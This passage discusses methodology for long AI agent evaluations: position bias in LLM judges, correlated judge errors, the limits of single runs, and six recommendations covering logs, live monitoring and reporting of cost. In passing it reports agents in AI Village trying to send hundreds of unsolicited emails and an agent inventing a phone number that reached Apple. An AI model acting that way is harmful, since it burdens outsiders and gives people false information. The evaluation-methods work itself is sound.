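Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show that a model can judge very consistently and still be inaccurate. They collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, mostly choices between two answers. Two of the models gave nearly the same verdicts every time but were strongly influenced by which answer came first. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position about 69% of the time, although every answer appeared equally often in both positions. Labelling transcripts is a different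 task, but a judge can repeat a mistake just as consistently when doing it.

Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability.

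A single run can look like a large sample because its transcript contains many observations. Two hypotheses in 580 outputs give a 95% Wilson interval of 0.1% to 1.2%. This narrow range depends on treating the outputs as independent, but they all follow from the same early decisions. The interval doesn't estimate how often the agent would propose hypotheses in another run, which might begin with a better idea.

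Coincidences within a run can mislead analysts too. Pilditch and colleagues report that a new phase of work began within three steps of 18 of the operator's 57 messages, and warn that this does not show that the messages caused the changes. The number may not even be unusual, because the run had 129 phases in 580 outputs. If the changes had been spread randomly, one would have followed within three steps of about half of all moments.

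In the log-analysis paper, Kirgis and colleagues argue that close reading of a few logs is worth more than additional runs. This is plausible if the evaluator wants to know why an agent failed or whether a pass was genuine, since more scores would not show either, but it is wrong if the evaluator wants to know how often the agent succeeds.

### Six recommendations for long evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations. They surveyed earlier work and found that almost every published evaluation lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or a report of cost alongside capability.

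| Recommendation | Distortion it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the test measures | Readers judge the same result by different standards | The evaluator may choose the standard after seeing the result |
| Document interventions | The agent gets credit for human work, or an evaluator quietly excuses its failures | Nobody knows whether it would have finished alone |
| Analyse and release logs | False passes, incidental failures and one-sided readings go unnoticed | Another run might go differently |
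| Monitor the run live | Harmful or invalid actions continue until someone reads the logs | Stopping the agent changes the run |
| Do dry runs | Faults in the scaffold or grading spoil the main run | The evaluator may tune the setup to the task |
| Report cost | The result depends on an unstated budget | Results at other budgets are unknown |

The first recommendation, that evaluators state what would follow from a success, could have prevented much of the argument about the C compiler. The headlines about the shadow evaluations show why evaluators should also state what would follow from a failure.

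Live monitoring matters most when an agent can affect other people. Kapoor and colleagues cite AI Village, a project in which agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A monitor might also have caught the iPhone agent's invented phone number before it reached Apple. Evaluators who use a monitor have to record each time it intervenes, because a warning that corrects the agent's work also helps the agent.

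Evaluators can remove several of the remaining problems by writing down, before the run, the success criterion, the stopping rule, the failures they will excuse and the categories they will use to analyse the transcript. Publishing these choices with a date would cost almost nothing compared with a second run, and would let readers check that the result did not influence the choices.

Success rates, rankings and most claims about causes still require repeated runs. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting figures such as pass@k or successes per dollar where feasible. To investigate why the agent produced too few hypotheses, Pilditch and colleagues suggest requiring it to compare several ideas before it starts writing, then running the setup repeatedly with and without this requirement. If the agent produced more ideas and better papers with the requirement, the original setup would be partly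 to blame.
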